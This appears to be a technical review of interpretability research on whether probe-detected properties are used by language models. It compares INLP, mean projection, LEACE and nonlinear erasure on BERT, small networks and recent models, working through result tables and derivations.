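The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for coarse part of speech. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by 4.5, and giving the labels back fully restored accuracy. The pattern for named entities is similar but smaller, and accuracy fell slightly short of a full recovery.

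Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but the evidence is weak. Removing random directions did almost as much damage, and giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.78%. They accept that INLP must have removed unrelated features along with the labels, and they attribute this partly to the large number of directions removed.

Erasing phrase boundaries raised accuracy by 0.21 points for starts and 0.32 for ends. Random removal lowered it by 0.25 and 0.14 points, so erasure did 0.46 points better in both cases. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.21 points means 21 more correct words in every 10,000, and the table gives no margins of error. The KL divergence was only 0.01 after each erasure, the same as after random removal, compared with 3.21 after erasing coarse part of speech. Where the top prediction changed, the leading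 candidates must mostly have had nearly equal probabilities before the erasure.

INLP had also raised scores in Ravfogel and colleagues' work. After they erased gender from word vectors, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. They also erased gender from three kinds of input to a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1% with word counts, but fell by more than 5 points with FastText word vectors and with BERT's hidden states. They retrained the final classifier on the edited input, which may have contributed to the rise. Elazar and colleagues measured the rises for phrase boundaries without retraining anything.

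### Probe accuracy and importance

Elazar and colleagues compared the probe accuracy for each property with BERT's word-prediction accuracy after they erased that property. The rank correlation was 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. They concluded that probe accuracy does not indicate how important a property is to the task.

The correlation only weakly supports this conclusion. With only six properties, it would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Raw probe accuracy is also hard to compare across properties. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, 93.53%, but guessing the most common class already gives 86.09%. If we rank the properties by how far the probe improves on that guess, the correlation with the damage from erasure is 0.77, which is far from zero but still not significant.

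The damage is also a poor measure of a property's importance, because INLP removed very different numbers of directions for different properties. In the unmasked results, the properties rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions removed. Subtracting the damage caused by the random control moves dependency labels from first place to fourth. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and decline to rank the properties by importance.

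Phrase boundaries are stronger evidence than the correlation that BERT may not use information a probe can detect. A probe detects phrase starts about 26 points better than guessing, but erasing this information from the last layer doesn't hurt BERT's prediction of visible words.

### Results when the word is hidden

In the masked setting, erasing phrase boundaries lowers accuracy:

| Property | Probe | Directions removed | Original | Property erased | Random control | Labels given back |
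|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.19 | 820 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.32 | 675 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.40 | 240 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Named entity | 90.68 | 95 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
| Phrase start | 85.53 | 35 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 83.21 | 52 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

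Erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, compared with 0.25 for the random control. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.52 points, compared with 0.44 for the control. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, these larger drops mean that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it infers a word from context.

The results probably differ between the settings because phrase boundaries help BERT narrow down the candidates for a hidden word, which it doesn't need to do when it can see the word. But the hidden states also differ between the settings, and INLP removed a different number of directions from each, so we can't conclude that the same direction helps in one setting and hurts in the other.

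The result for dependency labels is uninformative because the erasure destroyed the hidden states. Accuracy was 4.67% after both erasure and random removal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) explains that the count of 820 directions exceeds the 768 entries in a hidden state because it multiplies 20 rounds by 41 classes. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries for their replication.

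### Which words the erasure affects

Elazar and colleagues broke down the masked results for coarse part of speech by the kind of word that BERT had to predict. The table shows some of the word classes:

| Class of the hidden word | Original | Part of speech erased | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
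| Punctuation | 80.71 | 47.03 | 81.02 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |
| Other | 70.59 | 52.94 | 76.47 |

Erasing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions most for small, closed classes of words, such as conjunctions and determiners ("the", "a"), where knowing the part of speech leaves only a few candidates. It hurt predictions of nouns and verbs much less, since thousands of candidates remain even when the part of speech is known.

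The errors were also the kind expected from removing part-of-speech information. In sentences that the researchers inspected, BERT's predictions of "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. This supports the view that the erased directions carried part-of-speech information that BERT was using, because indiscriminate damage would not obviously produce this confusion.

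In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between one class and all the others. Erasing the distinction between determiners and other words reduced overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Erasing the noun distinction reduced it to 55.79%, slightly below the 56.05% to 56.49% after random removal.

The random control raised accuracy for three of the word classes in the table. Determiners gained 1.24 points, punctuation marks 0.31 and "other" words 5.88. The gain for "other" words probably means very little. All three accuracies for that class are multiples of 1/17, so the gain could come from a single word out of 17. Determiners are common, so their gain is less likely to be due to chance. The damage may have pushed BERT towards frequent words such as "the", which would raise accuracy when the hidden word was a determiner and lower it elsewhere, but the study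 did not test this.

Removing random directions can therefore raise accuracy on part of a dataset by more than the gains from erasing phrase-boundary information, even though it lowered overall accuracy here from 56.98% to 54.55%. So a rise on some group of words is not by itself evidence that the removed directions held anything harmful. This does not explain the phrase-boundary results, though, because there the random control lowered accuracy and erasure raised it.

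### Erasing properties at earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from the hidden states at each of BERT-base's 12 layers and let the remaining layers run on the result. These erasures may not last, because later layers can recompute a property from non-linear traces or from the special tokens the researchers left unedited, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence.

New probes trained on the later layers measured how much of the erased information came back. In the unmasked setting, erasing coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered these probes' accuracy by only about 6 to 13 points, while erasing it from the upper layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. In the masked setting, the lower layers mattered more. After erasure from layer 2, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, when always guessing the most common class gives 32%.

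The next experiment measured the effect on word prediction of erasure at each layer, compared with random removal at the same layer. In the masked setting, erasing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. The most important layers were 5 and 7 for phrase starts and layer 6 for phrase ends. In the unmasked setting, coarse part of speech and named entities both mattered most at layer 11, where erasing them lowered accuracy by 41 and 31 points, respectively.

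These results partly disagree with an earlier account of BERT, which placed part-of-speech processing in the lower layers because probes could decode it there. Probes on unmasked words could decode part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but word prediction depended on it most near the top. (The earlier account studied a larger version of BERT, which may explain some of the difference.)

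Elazar and colleagues also report that, in the unmasked setting, erasure improved word prediction for every property at some layers. If they mean that accuracy rose above the intact model's, such rises are common and not limited to phrase boundaries. However, the graph supporting the statement plots the difference between erasure and the random control, so a positive value could mean only that erasing the property reduced accuracy less than removing random directions did. The text does not give the accuracies needed to tell whether these layers exceeded the intact model.

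In a footnote, Elazar and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), as showing similar behaviour. That study did raise a language model's accuracy by editing its activations, but the edits added correct information. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, and its task was to choose between singular and plural verbs. After the model had read the subject of a sentence, the researchers used a probe to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, then adjusted the activations to move the probe's output towards the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones.

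The result shows that the probe found features the LSTM used. This sufficiency test supplies the correct answer, so it gives no reason to expect that erasing information would help.

### "Slightly harm" and "not being used"

Word-prediction accuracy rose when phrase-boundary information was removed. Elazar and colleagues conclude that phrase boundaries are not important for word prediction at the last layer and that "they slightly harm it". They suggest that the information is "simply not being used at this part of the model" because an earlier part has already processed it.

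These statements conflict if taken literally. If nothing after the last layer used the erased directions, removing them would not have changed any predictions, and accuracy would have stayed at exactly 94.00%.

Since the last step is a matrix multiplication, we can work out what must have happened. Let uᵥ be the row of the matrix for word v and bᵥ its offset, so that the word's logit is uᵥ·h + bᵥ. Let r be the part of the hidden state that INLP removes. Erasure then lowers the logit of word v by uᵥ·r. The gap between the correct word c and a rival d changes by

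−(u_c − u_d)·r

If r contributed equally to every word's logit, removing it would change no predictions. Accuracy rose, so removing r must have corrected more predictions than it broke. In the corrected cases, r had contributed more to a rival word's logit than to the correct word's. The erased directions together were therefore a driver in this report's sense, though a weak one.

The two statements are compatible if "not being used" means "not helping". BERT could use phrase boundaries in its middle layers, and the boundary information left in the last hidden state could still affect the word scores without helping to predict the correct word. Earlier processing would then explain why the information is present at the last layer, but not why it lowers accuracy there.

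The evidence for earlier processing is indirect because the finding that phrase boundaries matter most in layers 5 to 7 comes from the masked setting, while accuracy rose in the unmasked one.

Phrase boundaries also may not have been what lowered accuracy. INLP removes any feature that helps its probes predict phrase boundaries, including features that only correlate with them, such as a word's position in the sentence, and any of these could have been responsible. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to about 97%, but this can't settle the question because the experiment also retrained the prediction layer, which could learn to benefit from the labels or ignore them regardless of their earlier effect.

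Elazar and colleagues warn readers to be "cautious of causal interpretations". They say that what INLP removes only approximates the property, because INLP removes only linear information and its probes can rely on any feature that happens to match the labels. They saw a sign of this problem when they erased a property from one layer and probes on later layers occasionally detected it better than before. They add that a model may not represent a property such as part of speech separately from everything else, in which case no method could remove it without removing other information too.

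### What the paper says about noise

The rise may have occurred because the erased directions carried noise that saturated BERT's confidence, giving wrong words scores that the evidence did not justify. Elazar and colleagues do not make this claim in the main text or appendices, and they report no measure of confidence. The KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities changed, but not whether BERT became more or less confident.

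The main text mentions noise in a different context, citing Hewitt and Liang for the finding that probes can succeed even on "linguistically meaningless noise". That noise is the random tags in their control task, which are labels that a probe learns, not disturbances in the hidden states. Ravichander and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, use "random noise" for the irrelevant letter in their artificial strings. Neither study claims that either kind of noise makes a model overconfident.

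In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase Hewitt and Liang's random tags from BERT in the masked setting. Word prediction got worse faster than when they removed random directions, but more slowly than when they erased the real linguistic properties. Their explanation is that a probe for the random tags has to tell words apart, so erasing what it finds removes information about word identity, which BERT needs to predict words.

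## Whether removal actually removes the information

Removing a direction to test a model is meant to erase one property and leave everything else intact. But the property may still be readable from the rest of the hidden state, or the edit may destroy other information.

### Retraining the probe after removal

Jiang tested whether single-direction removal makes a property unreadable by training a new probe on the edited hidden states. The networks had four layers, with hidden states of 128 entries, and learned one of three tasks:

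- parity: after each digit in a string of zeros and ones, say whether the number of ones so far is odd;
- shuffles: keep track of which of six possible orders three objects are in as they are rearranged;
- brackets: after each bracket in a sequence, give the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

In each task, Jiang probed for the answer that the network had to give. Jiang used five kinds of network: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, newer designs that carry a running state through the sequence. Jiang trained each kind four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks.

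In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For a transformer on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. For a Mamba network on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. This can happen when a value is stored twice, as in the earlier example h = (y, y), because a new probe can read the remaining copy.

When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they warned that several directions can each partly capture the same property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case with truth probes in which removing one probe direction had no effect on behaviour. It calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative" because the property remained fully decodable from what was left.

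An edit can also miss its target because the probe and the edit act on different vectors. Common software for Mamba returns each layer's update and the running sum separately, and the sum doesn't yet include that layer's update. Jiang found that this sum differed from the true hidden state by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

### Erasing whole subspaces

Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, stopping early if a new probe fell to chance. The table gives some of the results, each averaged over four networks. "Loss" is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

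| Task | Network | Loss, 32 directions | Loss, 32 random | Directions at end | New probe's accuracy | Loss at end | Loss, as many random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Transformer | 82.9% | 3.8% | 100 | 31.4% | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Brackets | LSTM | 57.1% | 28.1% | 100 | 42.2% | 85.7% | 63.1% |
| Parity | Transformer | 51.6% | 0.0% | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 36.8% | 0.0% | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
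| Parity | Mamba-2 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Shuffles | Transformer | 49.1% | 0.4% | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |

On parity and shuffles, removing a single direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%. Removing the larger subspaces lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. On brackets, 100 directions make up most of the layer, and removing that many at random also lowers accuracy severely. The comparison at 32 directions is therefore more informative for that task. At that size, the difference between removing the probe's directions and removing random ones is clear for the transformer and both Mamba designs, but less clear for the LSTM and GRU.

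The large losses on parity and shuffles are expected. In most of these networks, Jiang probed the last layer, where the hidden state goes straight to a normalisation step and the output, so the network can hardly give the right answer once the hidden state no longer contains it in readable form. These tasks are also a good test of single-direction removal, because we know that the network has to get the answer from that layer. Single-direction removal had almost no effect, so it would have led us to conclude, wrongly, that the network did not use the answer in that layer.

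Most of the subspace erasures were incomplete, since the new probe fell to chance within the limit in only three of the 15 combinations. INLP can also remove unrelated information along with its target, which could account for some of the loss. The random subspaces don't rule this out, because they matched the erased ones in number of directions but not in how much the hidden states varied along them.

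Erasure succeeded without lowering the network's accuracy in only one of the 60 networks, a Mamba network trained on parity. INLP needed to remove only 23 directions to bring a new probe down to 51.4%, where chance is 50%. If this result is reliable, the network did not need the linearly decodable form of the answer at that layer. It is unclear how the network still produced the answer with so little computation remaining. Results also varied widely between training runs, and Jiang advises against drawing strong conclusions from any single run.

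Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models fine-tuned for the same tasks, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, whose hidden states have 768 entries. On parity, removing up to 256 directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. The same Mamba model had lost only 0.02% when Jiang removed a single low-variance direction. The larger hidden states held the answer more redundantly, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the 256-direction limit. Jiang treats the losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure, although collateral damage would bias them upwards.

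Removing the probe direction also did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. On brackets, the probe on Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last of its 24 layers, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7%. Removing the probe direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46.3%, so testing only the layer with the best probe would have missed the larger effect.

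### When a linear probe can learn nothing

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, after erasure, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state.

If all the classes have the same average hidden state, a linear probe trained with a convex loss cannot achieve a lower loss than giving every example the same output. Logistic regression and most other ways of training probes use a convex loss. A linear probe's average output over a class is its output at the class's average hidden state, so equal average states give every class the same average output. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output, so giving every example that output would do at least as well. If the average states differ, some direction covaries with the label, and a probe can use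 it to reduce its loss.

This explains why new probes recovered so easily in Jiang's experiments. Let d = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the average hidden states of two classes. After single-direction removal, the difference is

d' = d − (d·ŵ)ŵ

Removing the probe direction ŵ eliminates the distance between the class means only if ŵ is parallel to d, the difference between those means. If the cosine of the angle between ŵ and d is q, a fraction √(1 − q²) of the distance remains. The probe-like directions in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, so removing one would leave 89% to 97% of the distance.

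### Mean projection and LEACE

The obvious remedy is to project out d itself, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) called mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For a property with more than two classes, one version projects out the difference between each class's average and the average of all the other examples. With k classes, only k − 1 of these differences are independent. Mean projection needed one direction to erase gender from GloVe word vectors, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds.

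Mean projection also deletes anything else that lies along d. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the method of Belrose and colleagues, avoids some of this damage in three steps:

1. Rescale the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated.
2. Project out the directions in which the rescaled states covary with the labels.
3. Undo the rescaling.

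Belrose and colleagues prove that the result satisfies the equal-averages condition. They also prove that no other linear edit that satisfies it, even one that adds a constant, makes a smaller average squared change to the hidden states.

For a yes-or-no property, their formula reduces to something familiar. Let w = Σ⁻¹c be the weights of the least-squares probe (the filter), c the pattern, and μ the average hidden state. If Σ has an inverse, then

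h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·c)] c

LEACE uses the filter to calculate how much to subtract, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. Removing a single direction found by a least-squares probe uses the filter for both steps, and mean projection uses the pattern for both.

In the earlier example with hidden states (y + n, n), the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The table assumes that the noise n has a standard deviation of 2.

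| Method | Edited hidden state | Can a linear probe decode y? | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-direction removal | (n + y/2, n + y/2) | Yes, with about 60% accuracy | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | No | 9 |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | No | 5 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | No | 1 |

LEACE removes y and leaves the noise in both coordinates unchanged. Mean projection removes y but also removes the noise from the first coordinate. If that noise carried information the network needed for something else, mean projection would damage the network and LEACE would not.

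Even for linear probes, the guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages and covariances, and it concerns a probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose one class has the value +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, and the other class has the values −1 and +9 in the same proportions. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, but the sign of the value still identifies the class 90% of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that outliers can pull a class's average away from most of its examples in this way, leaving classes that a well-placed boundary can still separate.

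### How much the choice of method matters

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP by erasing part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, after which a new probe could still predict part of speech better than guessing the most common class. The two methods also gave different results for where the information mattered. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

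Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also apply it at every layer of a language model. They worked from the first layer to the last, computing each edit from hidden states that the earlier edits had already changed. Edits computed from the intact model might fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Erasing part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

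An older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), erases the same linear information without adjusting for correlations between activations. It raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their overall frequency. If SAL had been compared only with removing random subspaces, part of speech would have seemed extremely important. A random control can show that the chosen directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but it can't distinguish the effect of the target property from the effect of anything else along those directions.

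### Repeating amnesic probing with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of the original amnesic probing experiments on BERT using INLP, mean projection and LEACE. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, at predicting words it could see. Each random control removed the same number of directions as the method above it.

| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
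|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random control | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random control | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random control | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. By the original study's standard, those two INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. The result for fine part of speech reverses the original one, in which random removal had left accuracy at 56.47%, probably because INLP needed more rounds in the rerun and removed 765 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions instead of 585.

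Mean projection and LEACE passed the random control for all three properties. They removed one direction per class, 12 to 45 in total, and removing that many random directions barely affected BERT. Both methods also passed the selectivity control. When the erased labels were given back, accuracy recovered to 96.6–96.8% in every case. After INLP, it recovered to only 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine part of speech.

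The replication supports the original conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but finds a much smaller effect. Erasing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered accuracy by 32.2 points in the original study and 21.2 in the replication. Mean projection lowered it by 7.3 points and LEACE by 3.9. Since all three methods aim to remove the same linear information, much of the drop under INLP probably came from removing other information as well. Mean projection also lowered accuracy more than LEACE for every property, as we would expect if it removes more non-target information than LEACE does.

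The erasures were about equally thorough. After mean projection or LEACE, new probes scored 14.3% on dependency labels, slightly above the 11.4% from always guessing the most common label. On fine part of speech they scored about 16%, against 13.2% from guessing, and on coarse part of speech they did worse than guessing. The LEACE guarantee doesn't rule out such small excesses, because it does not cover accuracy or new data. Most of the results come from a single run, but that is unlikely to explain the large gaps between the methods.

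### The rise that nobody has retested

The replication left out named entities and both phrase-boundary properties because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data. They argue that these properties would probably have added little, since INLP had not given clear results for them. That is reasonable for their question, which was whether the newer methods work better. But phrase boundaries were the properties whose erasure had raised BERT's accuracy, so the replication neither confirms nor undermines that rise.

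Retesting with mean projection or LEACE would remove only one direction for each property, whereas INLP removed more than 20. If accuracy still rose after LEACE, it would be harder to attribute the rise to collateral changes. If the rise disappeared, the additional directions removed by INLP would be the more likely cause.

The second outcome has a precedent. Erasing gender from word vectors with INLP had brought the vectors' similarities closer to human judgements. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues erased gender with mean projection instead, the correlation between the similarities and human judgements did not change. They had to add random projections to raise it to the level reached with INLP, so the improvement did not depend on removing gender. This explanation does not directly apply to phrase boundaries, because the random control lowered accuracy there.

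### Word classes that improved

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the effect of erasing coarse part of speech by the class of word that BERT had to predict. After LEACE, accuracy rose for three classes, by 8.70 points for adpositions (words such as "of" and "in"), 11.11 for numbers and 0.85 for nouns.

The paper doesn't give the number of words in each class, but we can estimate it from the percentages. Accuracy on adpositions rose by 8.70 points from 56.52%, which fits a rise from 13 out of 23 to 15. Accuracy on numbers rose from 22.22% to 33.33%, which fits a rise from two out of nine to three. For nouns, the smallest class size that fits is 117, and the rise would be one noun. On these estimates, the three gains total four words.

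The true counts could be multiples of these. But estimating all 12 classes the same way gives about 330 words, of which BERT originally predicted 57% correctly. This matches its usual accuracy when the word is hidden, so the breakdown probably comes from a small sample of masked words. Mean projection raised accuracy on adjectives by 4.17 points, or one word in 24, and INLP raised accuracy on numbers by one word in nine. The breakdown includes no random control, and with so few words, gains of this size could easily be due to chance.

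### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues proposed two scores for evaluating an edit. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changes other properties. Their overall score, *reliability*, is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does badly on either one gets a low score.

Their test case was BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the target property is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property is the number of the nearer noun, "keys". To score an edit, they trained separate "validation probes" on sentences not used to design the edit. In the probes' training sentences, the numbers of the two nouns were statistically independent, so a probe for one could not succeed by detecting the other.

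If a removal is complete, a validation probe should give every value of the property the same probability. For a property with two values, where p is the probability that the probe gives to one of them, completeness is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

averaged over the examples. It is 1 if the probe is always undecided and 0 if it is always certain. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other property, scaled so that the largest possible change gives zero.

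| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches the property to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The scores are for BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that gave the highest reliability. RLACE finds the directions to remove by training a projection and a probe against each other. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the hidden state to the opposite side of each classifier's boundary. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probes still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average.

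INLP may still have removed the information, because Canby and colleagues never retrain their validation probes on the edited states. Suppose that an edit erases all information about number, but an old probe assigns every edited state a 90% probability of being singular. Completeness is then only 0.2, even though a new probe could learn nothing about number from these states. Checking whether the information is still there requires a retrained probe, because a validation probe only tests whether something trained on normal hidden states still reads a definite value from the edited ones.

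A good argument for the second kind of test is that the model's later layers, like a validation probe, are frozen and can't adapt to the edited states. If those layers treat every subject as singular after an edit, the model's behaviour reflects that false value as well as the loss of information. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scored badly because no real sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the edited states are unlike anything the probes were trained on. Those states could also be unlike anything the later layers processed in training.

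Canby and colleagues conclude that switching a property's value is a more reliable way to study a model than removing it. Switching can show that a direction is a driver, because a model given the wrong grammatical number will choose the wrong verb form if it uses that information at all. But it can't show whether the model would do better without the information. They tested neither mean projection nor LEACE, so we don't know how these methods would score.

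### Information that linear probes miss

All the removal methods so far target linear information. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one class and always 0 in the other. Its average is zero in both classes, so LEACE leaves it alone, and no linear probe can learn to separate the classes. But a neural network layer can easily compute the activation's absolute value, which identifies the class perfectly.

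After Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors with mean projection, a non-linear classifier could still recover it with 81.6% accuracy, slightly lower than after INLP.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can remove all non-linear information about a property without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a hidden state could contain the property in encrypted form, and the method would have to detect it in that form.

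Kernel methods map hidden states into a larger space of non-linear features and erase the property linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Their method trains a series of encoders to minimise a general measure of statistical dependence between the hidden states and the property. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use a projection instead in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, and bring the accuracy of non-linear probes close to chance in some configurations. The property becomes harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions, so thorough erasure again puts other information at risk.

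Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the property, and a decoder to reconstruct the hidden state from the code and the property's value. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent, the code contains everything in the hidden state except the property. Training may not meet either condition, and the proof also assumes that the property is independent of everything else in the hidden state.

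In one test, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Gender became nearly unrecoverable, at about 56% accuracy, but a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% with the method of Akbari and colleagues, or 61% when that method was trained with the profession labels.

This progress isn't yet enough for amnesic probing, because BERT's later layers weren't trained on vectors like the code and can't process it. The decoder can turn the code back into a hidden state, but it needs a value for the property to do so, and the resulting hidden state contains the property again.

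## Experiments that separate readouts from drivers in recent language models

Erasure starts from what a probe can detect. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers also looked first for the parts of the hidden state that most affect the model's answers, then checked how closely a probe's direction matched them.

### Counting the days between two dates

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd. Google's Gemma 2 2B got 42% of them right.

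They trained a ridge-regression probe on separate prompts to predict where a date falls in the year. Its two targets were the sine and cosine of the date's position on a 365-day circle, which puts 31 December next to 1 January. At layer 1 the probe explained 98% of the variance in these targets. Removing its directions from that layer lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Fadnavis and colleagues then used DAS at the same layer to look for directions with a large effect. They found a four-dimensional subspace whose removal lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. Removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. Removing a DAS subspace also lowered accuracy in other models, from 44% to 0% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B.

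The date probe's high accuracy is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Fadnavis and colleagues also trained date probes on copies of Pythia 1.4B saved at different stages of training. The probe accounted for 95.6% of the variance on the untrained copy, which had random weights, and 99.8% on the final one. Layers with random weights still preserve information about which words were in the prompt, including the date.

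### Why random subspaces are almost perpendicular

Fadnavis and colleagues compared the probe's subspace with the DAS subspace by measuring the angles between them. Two k-dimensional subspaces form k angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any unit vector in one subspace and any unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the rows of U and V form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UVᵀ. The paper calls the average of the k angles the readout–mediator angle, where "mediator" means the DAS subspace.

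For Gemma 2 2B the angle was 88.3° with two dimensions and 87.9° with four, which is about what chance would produce. The squared entries of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The vector's squared cosine with any fixed direction therefore averages 1/d, and the squared length of its projection onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace averages k/d. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 entries, so for two random four-dimensional subspaces a typical squared cosine is 4/2,304, or 0.0017. This gives a cosine of about 0.042 and an angle of about 87.6°. The same calculation with two dimensions gives 88.3°.

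An angle of 88° therefore means that the probe's directions overlap with the DAS subspace about as much as random directions would. Learned directions can be closer, as in the study of birth years by Emneby and colleagues, where the best ridge direction came within 26° of the DAS direction.

The angle also poorly predicts how much damage a removal does. This table compares ways of choosing four directions to remove from layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. The gradient method picks directions along which small changes to the hidden state most affect the probability of the correct answer.

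| Directions removed | Angle to DAS subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| Ridge probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| INLP | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| Top principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Gradient | 85.3° | 5.0 |
| DAS | 0° | 42.0 |

The LEACE directions and the top principal components lie at almost the same angle to the DAS subspace. Removing the LEACE directions raised accuracy by one point, while removing the principal components lowered it by 18.5 points.

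Fadnavis and colleagues prove that the angle limits the damage, but their proof assumes that hidden states vary equally in every direction. At this layer, most of the variance lies in about a dozen directions. Removing a direction u changes the hidden state by an amount h·u, and the angle determines only what share of that change falls inside the DAS subspace, so even a small share can still matter when the change is very large.

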